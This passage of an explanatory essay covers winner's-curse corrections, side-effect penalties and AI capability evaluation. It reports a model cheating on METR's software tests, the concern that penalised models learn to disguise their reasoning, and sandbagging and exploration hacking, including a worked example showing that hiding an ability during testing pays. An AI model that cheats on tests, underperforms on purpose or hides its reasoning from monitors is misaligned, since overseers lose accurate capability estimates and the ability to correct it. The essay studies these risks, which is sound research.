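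ARIA increased the number of filled cells in the corrected archives by at least 50% on every task. On the ant, it filled more cells than the illusory archive had appeared to fill. Some cells left empty in the original map were therefore attainable, even though many of its entries described behaviour that the stored policies didn't reliably produce. ARIA takes a lot of computing time, about 10 hours for the ant and 18.5 for the walker, and it makes only a policy's features more consistent, not its score.

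### Shrinking the winning estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each measurement with what the supervisor expected before the test. Let m be the average that the supervisor would expect of an untested policy, τ² the variance of true averages between policies, x the measurement, and σ² the variance of the noise. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the best estimate of the policy's true average is

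(σ²·m + τ²·x) / (σ² + τ²)

This *shrinks* the measurement towards m, and shrinks it more when the noise is larger. With m = 6 and equal variances, a reading of 8.5 becomes 7.25.

If m and the variances are right, a supervisor who chooses the policy with the highest shrunk estimate will not be disappointed on average. The formula gives each policy's expected true value given all the measurements. The supervisor's choice depends only on those measurements, so knowing which policy was chosen adds no information beyond what the estimate already uses.

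When every policy has had the same amount of testing, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged, and a commenter on the LessWrong post reasonably objects that the supervisor will still choose the same option. The ranking can change when the noise differs between policies. Suppose one policy scores 8.5 on a single day and another averages 7.8 over 25 days. With the same m and τ² as before, the first estimate shrinks to 7.25 and the second only to about 7.7, so the second policy is the better choice.

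Choosing m and τ² is harder, and Ben-Haim and several commenters on the LessWrong post ask where they come from. At the depot with one road, the policies don't differ at all, so τ² is zero and the right estimate is 6. A supervisor who assumed that τ² equals σ² would still expect 1.25 parcels too many. The supervisor can learn the values partly from the map itself. The variance between readings is τ² + σ², and repeated tests of a few policies give an estimate of σ². If the readings of 100 policies vary no more than one policy's readings do from day to day, nearly all the differences on the map are noise. Gelman recommends a full version of this idea, called hierarchical Bayes, as one of two corrections.

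Shrinkage only works for policies that resemble one another. Suppose a supervisor has learned from 100 road policies to expect six parcels, with a standard deviation of 1, and then one robot finds a route through the garden. It delivers ten parcels on its first test, which is its true average, but the formula shrinks the estimate to eight. Shrinkage lowers a high score by the same amount whether it came from luck or from a better policy, so it may delay the entries that exploration was meant to find.

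Ben-Haim proposes an alternative that needs no expectation in advance. The supervisor states the least acceptable outcome, then asks how large the measurement error could be before the policy fell below it. For a reading x with typical error s and a requirement q, the margin is (x − q)/s. If the supervisor needs seven parcels, the policy that reads 8.5 after one day has a margin of 1.5, while the one that averages 7.8 over 25 days has a margin of 4 because its error is only 0.2. If the supervisor needs 7.7, the margins are 0.8 and 0.5, so the method favours the less-tested policy. This shows clearly how a higher requirement pushes the supervisor towards riskier entries. But the margins also depend on selected readings. Luck alone gives the best-looking of the 100 policies that truly average six a margin of about 2.5 over a requirement of six.

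### Testing the winner again

Fresh tests remove the bias from an estimate without any assumption about how policies differ. If the supervisor picks the policy that scored 8.5 and runs it for another 25 days, its average over those days will be close to six, because the first day's luck doesn't affect the later ones. This takes 125 test days in total, compared with 2,500 if all 100 policies were tested for 25 days each. One of the LessWrong commenters similarly advises spending the remaining effort trying to disprove the best-looking options.

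The supervisor has to keep the old reading out of the new average. Including it would give (8.5 + 25 × 6)/26, or about 6.1. The error is small after 25 fresh days, but after only one the average would be 7.25.

Using the fresh data to select a policy again also brings back the bias. Suppose the supervisor retests the top ten policies for 25 days each and again picks the highest. The winner's new average will be too high by about 1.54 × 0.2, or 0.3 parcels, so the policy needs another test before anyone relies on that number. If the supervisor instead tests policies one at a time, for one fresh day each, until one scores at least eight, the search will take 44 tests on average and will end with a "success" even though no policy truly averages eight. Some statistical intervals stay valid after selection, and they belong with the bounds discussed later.

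Fresh tests repeat the same measurements, so they cannot reveal that the robot earned a good score by trampling the flower bed. They can also leave the supervisor with an accurate report on a poor choice. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) raises this second problem with the usual practice of choosing a policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another. The evaluation is unbiased, but it can't make an ineffective policy better, and it may fail to detect a real improvement.

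Suppose a company has records from a period when its robot chose between an old and a new route by coin toss, and wants to know how the robot would do if it always took the new one. A standard method counts each new-route day twice and ignores the old-route days, which make up about half the records. The further a proposed policy departs from the recorded one, the more unevenly the method weights the records and the noisier the estimate usually becomes. Bastani and colleagues therefore look for policies that offer the best compromises between expected improvement and expected *z-score* in the final test. The z-score is the improvement divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 usually counts as convincing.

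One of their examples can be adapted to the courier. Two districts would gain equally from the new route, but results in the first vary ten times as much as in the second. Switching completely in both districts gives the largest improvement, but its expected z-score is 2.0, so the policy would pass the usual test only about half the time. The policy with the highest z-score switches completely in the second district and barely at all in the first. It achieves about half of the possible gain with a z-score of 10. Bastani and colleagues prove that between these two policies, any increase in expected improvement lowers the z-score. They also construct cases, which they call somewhat pathological, in which adding more and noisier data makes the policy with the largest expected improvement harder to confirm.

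Almost all of these compromise policies randomise, and some of the courier's customers have refused to accept this. The method also applies to single decisions, such as which route to take today. Its formulas assume that the company knows the average and variance of each result, but in practice the company has to estimate both. Bastani and colleagues expect this to make the chosen policies worse than the ideal ones, but report that in simulations the method still found convincing improvements where ordinary optimisation failed.

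The method also requires that the recorded policy had a positive probability of choosing every option. If the robot never took the garden route, reweighting its records cannot estimate what would happen there. Choosing with the final test in mind favours policies close to what the company already does. This protects the supervisor from lucky readings but steers testing away from the parts of the map where outcomes are most likely to be missing.

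## Maps that record the result and not the route

An outcome map can lead a supervisor to order something harmful even if it has none of the errors described so far. The mapping from policies to points is *many-to-one*, because each point records only a few numbers, and policies that behave very differently can share the same numbers.

In a simple case, the courier can reach the point (8, 5.5) either by taking the night route or by tossing a coin each day to choose between the road and the shortcut. The night route never touches the flower bed, but with the coin toss the courier tramples it on half of all days. Mixing the two policies gives the same averages, with trampling on anywhere from none to half of the days. An order for eight parcels and 5.5 kWh therefore doesn't determine how often the courier tramples the flower bed, and the map shows the whole range as a single dot.

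At (9, 5.25) the harmless option is gone. Let r, n and s be the shares of days that the robot spends on the road, the night route and the shortcut. It can't spend any days idling, because parcels plus four times the kWh comes to 30 for each working route and for (9, 5.25), but to 0 for an idle day. So the shares have to satisfy

r + n + s = 1 and 6r + 8n + 10s = 9

Subtracting eight times the first equation from the second gives 2s − 2r = 1, or s = r + ½. These are the two extreme mixtures and one in between:

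| Road | Night route | Shortcut | Average parcels | Average kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 9 | 5.25 |
| 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 9 | 5.25 |
| 25% | 0% | 75% | 9 | 5.25 |

With these four policies, any order for (9, 5.25) results in a trampled bed at least every other day. The robot's designers can't prevent this by making the robot choose more carefully among the policies that fulfil the order, because all of them cause this damage.

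The same algebra works for the rest of the triangle. An order for p parcels and e kWh requires the robot to take the shortcut through the garden bed on at least (5.5p − 8e)/15 of days, or on none if that number is negative. Even a modest energy saving can therefore require crossing the bed. Eight parcels at 5.5 kWh don't require the shortcut. At 5 kWh the robot has to take it on at least 27% of days, and at 4 kWh, the least energy that eight parcels can take, on 80%.

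### A perfect map has the same defect

If the company's neighbour replaced the flower bed with gravel, every meter reading would stay the same, and so would the map. No calculation from the map could therefore show whether the shortcut is harmless, even if the company had averaged a million days of readings for every route.

More testing shrinks estimation errors, but it does nothing about hidden damage, and better exploration can even make matters worse. The courier that never entered the garden has a map of exactly the outcomes it can attain without trampling anything. Correcting the map's false exclusions would add only outcomes that involve some damage.

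A recent evaluation of an AI model shows how much can depend on the route. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test or broke the task's rules instead of doing the work as intended. METR published three figures in June:

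- about 11.3 hours if runs that cheated count as failures, which is METR's usual practice;
- about 71 hours if METR discards those runs;
- over 270 hours if they count as successes.

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, although all three calculations use the same runs of the same model. A test record that held only passes and fails from an automatic scorer would have supported only the largest figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure at nearly seven working weeks, while the smallest, 11.3 hours, is roughly the same as the figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

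METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours for the first and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the second, because discarding runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Even with every run included, only five of the test suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

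Even the strictest figure could be too high or too low. Cheating that METR failed to detect would still count as success. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly, so scoring the run as a failure could understate its ability. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

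### Recording more quantities

The courier company could simply measure the share of days on which flowers are trampled and record it in a third column. The night route would then be at (8, 5.5, 0) and the coin toss at (8, 5.5, 0.5), so they would no longer share a point. A supervisor considering nine parcels for 5.25 kWh would see a third number of at least 0.5 and could decide whether the extra parcel was worth the trampling. The traffic designers did this when they gave the school its own pollution metric, and it is probably the best remedy for any harm that people already know about.

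But somebody has to think of the flowers before the map can record them. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) compare this to the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in AI research. An action can have many effects, and nobody can list all the bad ones in advance. Each new quantity also makes the map harder to fill in. At five levels per quantity, the walking robot's archive has 15,625 cells for six quantities, and would have almost 9.8 million for ten.

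One answer is to record something broad, such as how much the surroundings differ from what they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built test levels with such a measure in *SafeLife 1.0*. The levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red cells, and then has to find the exit. Green cells don't affect its score, but many green patterns are fragile, and they often lie in the agent's way.

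To score the damage, Wainwright and Eckersley:

1. let a copy of the level run without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted;
2. let both versions continue for another 1,000 steps, and work out how often each square is green in each version;
3. calculate how much green they would have to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other.

Averaging over 1,000 steps matters because some levels contain random growth, so even two untouched copies would differ at any one moment. A perfectly safe agent scores zero. Agents trained only on the points scored well above that. Their damage fell by 30–50% early in training as they learned to concentrate on the task, but after that they became more efficient without becoming safer.

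Wainwright and Eckersley insist that this score is for testing only, because an agent trained to lower it would learn to spare green cells rather than to avoid damage in general. The courier company faces a similar choice with each new meter. Once a quantity is on the map, supervisors will choose targets by it, and it will no longer be an independent check. It would make sense to keep a few broad measurements off the map and look at them only after choosing a target.

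### Limits on whole runs

Some harms depend on a whole run, so adding up readings from each step can't measure them. Suppose the flower bed recovers from one crossing a day but not from two. One robot crosses once every day and does no lasting damage. Another crosses twice on every other day and kills the flowers. Both average one crossing a day, so a meter that counts crossings would give them the same reading.

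Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, ask people to label complete runs instead. Each run gets one category, such as no side effect, mild or severe. A neural network then learns to predict the category from the sequence of states and actions, and the designer sets a limit dᵢ on the share of runs in each category i:

E[ Ĉᵢ(τ) ] ≤ dᵢ

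Here τ is a run and Ĉᵢ(τ) is the network's estimate of the probability that the run belongs to category i. The agent maximises its reward within these limits. During training, the penalty for a category grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays below it, so nobody has to set the trade-off between parcels and flower beds in advance.

Such a limit changes the map itself by shrinking the class of policies it covers. If the courier may trample the bed on at most a share d of days, it can deliver at most 8 + 2d parcels a day. With a limit of 10%, the map ends at 8.2 parcels, so the supervisor can't order nine by accident, even if they never find out why nine is unavailable. The point (9, 5.25) appears only once the limit reaches 50%.

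This remedy also requires someone to have noticed the harm, since people can only label what they recognise. Low and colleagues got their runs by first training an agent that ignored side effects, which is less acceptable in a real garden than in a simulator. If the network misses one trampling run in five, a limit of 5% on flagged runs allows trampling in 6.25% of all runs. That rate could rise, because training rewards the agent for any trampling that the network fails to flag. In the worst case, the robot would find a way across the bed that the network never recognises as trampling, and the limit would not restrain it.

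One advantage of the method, as Low and colleagues point out, is that experts find it easier to call a run "severe" than to give it a numerical cost. When someone discovers a new harm, the company can add labelled runs and retrain the network without redesigning the robot's states or its reward. This makes the method a reasonable way to learn from incidents, but it does not help prevent the first incident.

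### Penalties for lost options

Other researchers have looked for a penalty that needs no list of harms. The simplest version charges the agent for everything it changes. Wainwright and Eckersley tried this in SafeLife, with a fixed penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state:

| Task | Penalty per cell | Performance | Damage to green cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 0 | 48% of task | 0.35 |
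| Build patterns | 1 | 42% of task | 0.21 |
| Build patterns | 2 | 27% of task | 0.13 |
| Find the exit | 0 | 64% of levels | 0.62 |
| Find the exit | 0.1 | 6.7% of levels | 0.65 |

In static environments, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but worsened its performance. On the navigation levels, which contain moving and random patterns, even a slight penalty almost stopped the agent from finding the exit and didn't reduce the damage. In one task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance of randomly growing yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to make the level look as it had at the start.

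Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise lost options instead of change. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. Then compare the current state s with a baseline state b, which is where things would stand if the agent had done nothing:

d(s; b) = average over all states y of max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

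Suppose the courier robot can be in five places and there are two flower beds, each standing or trampled, which makes 20 states. If both beds are standing, the robot can still reach all 20. Once it has trampled one bed, it can no longer reach the 10 states in which that bed stands, and the penalty is 0.5. If it tramples both, it loses 15 states and the penalty is 0.75. A cruder rule that checks only whether the robot can restore the baseline would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after trampling the first bed, the robot would have no reason to spare the second.

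The choice of baseline can also cause unwanted behaviour. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because it could not be restored once eaten. In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without it. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both behaviours by resetting the baseline at each step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

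Two years later, much the same team found a fault in that solution. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent opens a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the baseline of "doing nothing from now on" includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper recommends a baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode. But the same kind of baseline had led the earlier agent to break the rescued vase, so both choices have known failures.

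The 2020 method rewards the agent for staying able to complete other tasks later, where each possible task is to reach some state. It ignores tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In small grid worlds, an exact version caused no side effects. A learned neural network approximation was less reliable. It averaged 0.12 broken vases per episode, compared with 1 for an agent without the extra reward. In a puzzle with three boxes, it averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for the agent without the extra reward. The exact version ran out of memory on that puzzle.

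Turner and colleagues took the idea to SafeLife, where the number of possible states runs into the billions. Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*. It subtracts a penalty for each action a in state s:

λ · | Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing) |

Here Q is the most that the agent could later earn on some auxiliary reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary reward had nothing to do with green cells. It was the output of a small network trained on what the agent saw while wandering at random. The reasoning is that destroying things reduces what an agent could achieve for many different goals, so even an arbitrary goal will often register the loss. Compared with an agent that had no penalty, the results were:

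| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% |

The last row is the most impressive, because on the same task the simple penalty on change usually left the agent with no reward. In the other three tasks, the simple penalty did as well or better on side effects, though the agent earned less reward. Turner and colleagues tested most agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. They also found that the agent stopped moving if the penalty was too strong. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an agent can cause less of a kind of damage that nobody described to it.

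These penalties depend on the agent's estimate of what it can attain, so errors in an outcome map also make the penalties wrong. The 2018 agents treated one state as unreachable from another until experience showed otherwise. If the courier never discovers that it could pick flowers for a customer, it receives no penalty for losing that option.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) raises a deeper objection, that these methods protect the agent's own future abilities when what matters is the effect on others. In its example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for a whole shift. The agent has lost nothing, because it can return the tool whenever it likes, but nobody else can work. The paper proposes adding others' expected future returns to the agent's reward, with weights that decide how much each counts.

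This fixes the example, but the agent then needs a probability distribution over what other people value, and the problem arose because it lacked much the same knowledge. A penalty on lost options works without such a distribution. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a compromise that uses people's feedback to give some states more weight than others. The neighbour could then say that states where the flowers are still standing matter more than most.

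### Judging the process

All three remedies above score what the agent brings about or makes impossible. A supervisor could also judge the agent's actions themselves. The courier might propose each turn to a dispatcher, who approves or rejects it before seeing how many parcels arrive.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a formal argument for taking this distinction seriously. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes and *deontological* if it scores actions directly, as when an AI system learns to imitate people. In their model, a designer has a true reward function but can only give the agent a *proxy*, an imperfect version written down in advance. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

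Catastrophe is defined relative to two baselines. The first, V₀, is the true value of the best policy available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with random settings, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the true value when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. This is typically much worse, because the agent has the skill to rearrange the world for no good purpose. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two.

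Their first theorem states that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) · D( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible, and p is the largest of these chances. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. The bound grows as p shrinks because any one good outcome may prove unattainable, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p good outcomes to be fairly sure that one is available.

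The proof makes strong assumptions: the agent maximises the proxy without restraint, the designer fixes the proxy before learning about the environment, and what the designer wants is statistically independent of what is attainable. It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that the designer likes one outcome gives no information about another that is almost identical. Marklund and colleagues relax this last assumption in a second theorem, where the agent generalises perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

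The theorem alone doesn't show that a safe proxy is impractical. With p at one in a million, V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues base their pessimistic conclusion on size estimates for a coding agent. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These estimates may be right, but they aren't part of the proof.

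In the theorem's model, an outcome can be the complete record of everything the agent will observe, so recording the whole route gives no protection if a capable agent then maximises a fixed score on that record. But the factor 1/p comes from not knowing what is attainable, so the theorem doesn't cover a supervisor who chooses from an accurate map. Such a map helps only if each point describes its outcome fully enough for the supervisor to see whether it is safe, which the courier's two numbers don't do.

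A third theorem applies when the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite and some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. In that case, there is always a proxy with very little information that improves on V₀, provided the agent optimises it weakly enough. Marklund and colleagues see this as a reason to limit what agents can do, but acknowledge that doing so also limits how useful the agents can be.

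Judging actions has a similar drawback. They point out that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but someone who judges each step has to recognise a good one. The courier's dispatcher may see nothing wrong with "turn right at the gate" if the dispatcher doesn't know what lies behind it. A dispatcher who approves only familiar turns will keep the robot out of the garden, but would also have rejected the night route the first time the robot proposed it.

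The supervisor can combine methods. The company could use the map to select a target and then have someone inspect the route before the robot follows it every day. A person who walks the route once will notice the flowers, even if nobody thought to list them. Marklund and colleagues suggest a related approach in which the designer watches the agent and keeps giving feedback, while the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of. They haven't yet shown when this would avert catastrophe.

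Whether inspection keeps working depends on how the company uses the results. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, and it credited OpenAI with monitoring the model's internal use and not training against its written reasoning. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, it may learn to disguise that reasoning. METR would therefore be more worried by a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since it might only have learned to evade detection.

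## Deliberate underperformance

*Deliberate underperformance*, also called sandbagging, occurs when an agent scores below its ability because of how someone will use the score. It produces false exclusions, and repeating the same test does not correct them.

### Five reasons for eight parcels

Suppose testers ask the courier for ten parcels every day for a week, and every day it takes the night route and brings eight. Any of these could be the reason:

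| Reason | The robot's situation | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It can't steer through the gate | New hardware or new skills |
| Insufficient exploration | It never found the shortcut | Training behind the gate |
| Weak elicitation | It knows the shortcut, but this request doesn't trigger it | A better request |
| Refusal | It reports that it won't cross gardens | A different rule about gardens |
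| Deliberate underperformance | It avoids the shortcut because the company would retrain a robot that used it | A different use of the result |

The delivery record is the same in every row, and only the refusing robot gives its reason.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the capability itself, makes it do so. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. By this definition it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every prompt. This makes underperformance hard to measure,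 since, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, it has to be measured against the model's true ability, which may be unknown.

Refusal and deliberate underperformance can be hard to tell apart. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI models knowingly gave wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology to withhold dangerous information. Those models were hiding a refusal rather than protecting themselves from the consequences of a high score, but either motive leads to an underestimate of what a model can do.

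### Why an agent might hide what it can do

Even a robot with a harmless objective can benefit from hiding an ability. Suppose the company tests the courier robot for 5 days and then leaves it unobserved for 250. If the robot uses the shortcut during the test, the company will lock the garden gate afterwards, which limits the robot to eight parcels a day.

| Plan | Parcels during the test | Parcels afterwards | Total |
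|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut whenever the gate is open | 50 | 2,000 | 2,050 |
| Night route in the test, shortcut afterwards | 40 | 2,500 | 2,540 |
| Night route every day | 40 | 2,000 | 2,040 |

A robot that maximises parcels over the whole period does best by hiding the shortcut. A robot that maximises each day's parcels separately has no reason to hide it, because the shortcut lets it deliver ten parcels instead of eight on every test day. A robot that can't tell test days from ordinary ones can't follow the middle plan either. If it has to pick one route for all 255 days, it delivers ten more parcels in total by taking the shortcut.

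The argument depends on the agent having goals that reach beyond the test, knowing what the result will be used for, and being able to recognise when it is being tested. Jang and colleagues give a longer list for an agent that hides an ability during training. It has to recognise that it is in training and that its scores will change it. It must tend to reason about the consequences, reason well enough to find a workable plan, and act on the plan consistently. It also has to keep hiding the ability while training pushes against this. They consider possible motives such as avoiding extra safeguards, retraining or a decision not to deploy the agent.

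Scores can also mislead in this way when the agent has no such goals. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. A well-meaning developer could cause the same problem by accident, if a shallow attempt to delete dangerous knowledge only hides it.

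### Why repeated failures stop being informative

Suppose the supervisor gives even odds that the robot can deliver ten parcels, and a one in five chance that, if it can, it always withholds. Otherwise an able robot always succeeds. Before any test, the probabilities are 0.5 for unable, 0.1 for able but withholding, and 0.4 for able and willing. One failure rules out the willing robot, so the chance that the robot is able becomes

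0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6

A second failure was certain in both remaining cases, so it changes nothing, and neither does the thousandth. Compare an honest robot that succeeds on half of its attempts when able. After n failures, the chance that it is able is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is about 0.1% after ten. The last column below combines the two assumptions:

| Failures in a row | Honest, succeeds half the time if able | May withhold, otherwise always succeeds | May withhold, otherwise succeeds half the time |
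|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 17% |

The floor depends on the supervisor's initial guess about withholding. A guess of one in a hundred would give a floor of about 1%, and a guess of one in two would give a floor of a third. The supervisor can't tell which guess was right by observing more failures of the same kind, and needs a test that affects an unable robot differently from a withholding one.

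### Models told to fail or given a reason to

Language models can fail on request, and some of the best-known evidence of deliberate underperformance shows little more than that. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the old search for language in apes, describes the paper that introduced the term "sandbagging", in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In another study, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote that it needed to underperform. This result is more interesting than a model following an instruction to fail, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat.

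*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a design with two notes. In one, the model reads that a high arithmetic score will lead developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. The other attaches a penalty to a low score instead. Since both notes contain a threat, a difference in accuracy should come from the direction of the incentive.

Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, used a similar pair of notes with three models from 2024 on arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and coding. The plain note penalising high scores had little effect. The largest fall in accuracy across the twelve comparisons was 4.4 percentage points, for Llama 3.3 on arithmetic, and only that fall was clearly larger than sampling error. Accuracy rose in three comparisons.

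Prompts that Chaudhary tuned to cause underperformance did produce large falls in scores, but the models often didn't carry out the plans to fail that appeared in their reasoning. On 78% of the general-knowledge questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly under the other note, its reasoning showed an intention to underperform but its answer was still right. A stated intention to underperform is therefore weak evidence that a model's score is too low.

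Chaudhary argues that the failures were strategic because replacing the model's reasoning with its reasoning from the control condition restored the correct answer in 99.3% of cases. This shows the answers depended on the reasoning, but the replacement would also have restored the correct answers if the model had merely followed the prompt in its reasoning.

Jang and colleagues tested newer models in simulated training and varied how much they told the models. When told little more than that they were in training, most models answered honestly or hid a refusal. When the instructions also explained the stakes and supplied a strategy for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to about 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These drops suggest obedience more than independent scheming.

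In another version, 12 models had neutral instructions and could read about their training in files. A separate language model judged that models underperformed to influence their training in 23.3% of runs with the most information and, even with the least, in 17.9% (about 43 of 240). Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously. The first version supports this conclusion better than the second. Still, the researchers had planted the files, and many models that reasoned about their training never acted on it.

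### Training a model to underperform, then training it back

Researchers can test methods for uncovering hidden abilities on models trained to hide a known ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but below its own hidden level. This method may therefore underestimate abilities that exceed those of any available demonstrator.

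Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, ran a blind test of whether deliberate underperformance can be detected. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were benign, though two had odd behaviors such as switching languages. A second team had to identify the underperformers. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, it had classified one of the five correctly, and the only model it was confident about deploying was an underperformer. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly.

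One of the investigators' mistakes was to put the chance that a model called Yew was deliberately underperforming at 95%, when it was just weak. Yew was a copy of the small model they had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing, and they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The rules rewarded confident predictions, which probably inflated their estimate.

Training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored both underperformers' performance on that task, although the team ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. But benign models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a hard science test, and most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves.

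The size of a gain was also a poor guide to how much a model had withheld. Oak, which underperformed only on computer-security puzzles, gained about 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from being given its password. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a capability, which makes already accessible behaviour more reliable, from creating one, which expands what the model can reach. The name of the training method isn't enough to tell which has happened.

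Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one set of problems could unlock others, but training Oak on other tasks did not change its score on the security puzzles. Taylor and colleagues also warn that it may be easier to recover the abilities of password-locked models than those of a model that underperforms for its own reasons. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models made to withhold answers began giving them after brief further training. A model built to resist this took longer but eventually gave them too.

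### Avoiding exploration on purpose

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what an agent tries. In one common method, the agent makes a group of attempts, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If the robot courier takes the night route ten times and scores eight each time, no attempt beats the average, so training strengthens none of them. If it instead takes the shortcut through the garden on one of the ten attempts and scores ten, the average rises to 8.2. The shortcut scores 1.8 above that, so training makes the courier more likely to take it again.

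An agent could therefore prevent training from reinforcing the shortcut by never taking it. Jang and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*, defined as strategically altering exploration during training to influence the result. The training data look the same as those of a robot that never found the shortcut. But the agent already has the ability, so a similar prompt or a small change to the network would reveal it.

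To test whether a model can resist training that would reveal its ability, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fail coding problems that carried a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of the software tests when the sign was absent and 20% when it was present. Reinforcement learning restored much of the lost performance in a version lightly trained to fail, but barely improved a heavily trained one. When training rewarded accuracy on biology questions, accuracy fell on questions with the sign and rose on those without it. On a different coding benchmark, a model that was only instructed to underperform returned to normal within 100 training steps.

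Training the model to imitate good examples worked where reinforcement learning had failed, because imitation doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps, and the coding ability returned in about 100. Finer-grained scores also made resistance harder, since attempts that passed different numbers of tests received different scores that could be used in training. These experiments used one family of models and one reinforcement learning method. They show that a model can resist after researchers train it to, not that a model would learn to resist unaided. Good examples may also be unavailable for the abilities that evaluators worry about most.

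### Withholding or poor elicitation

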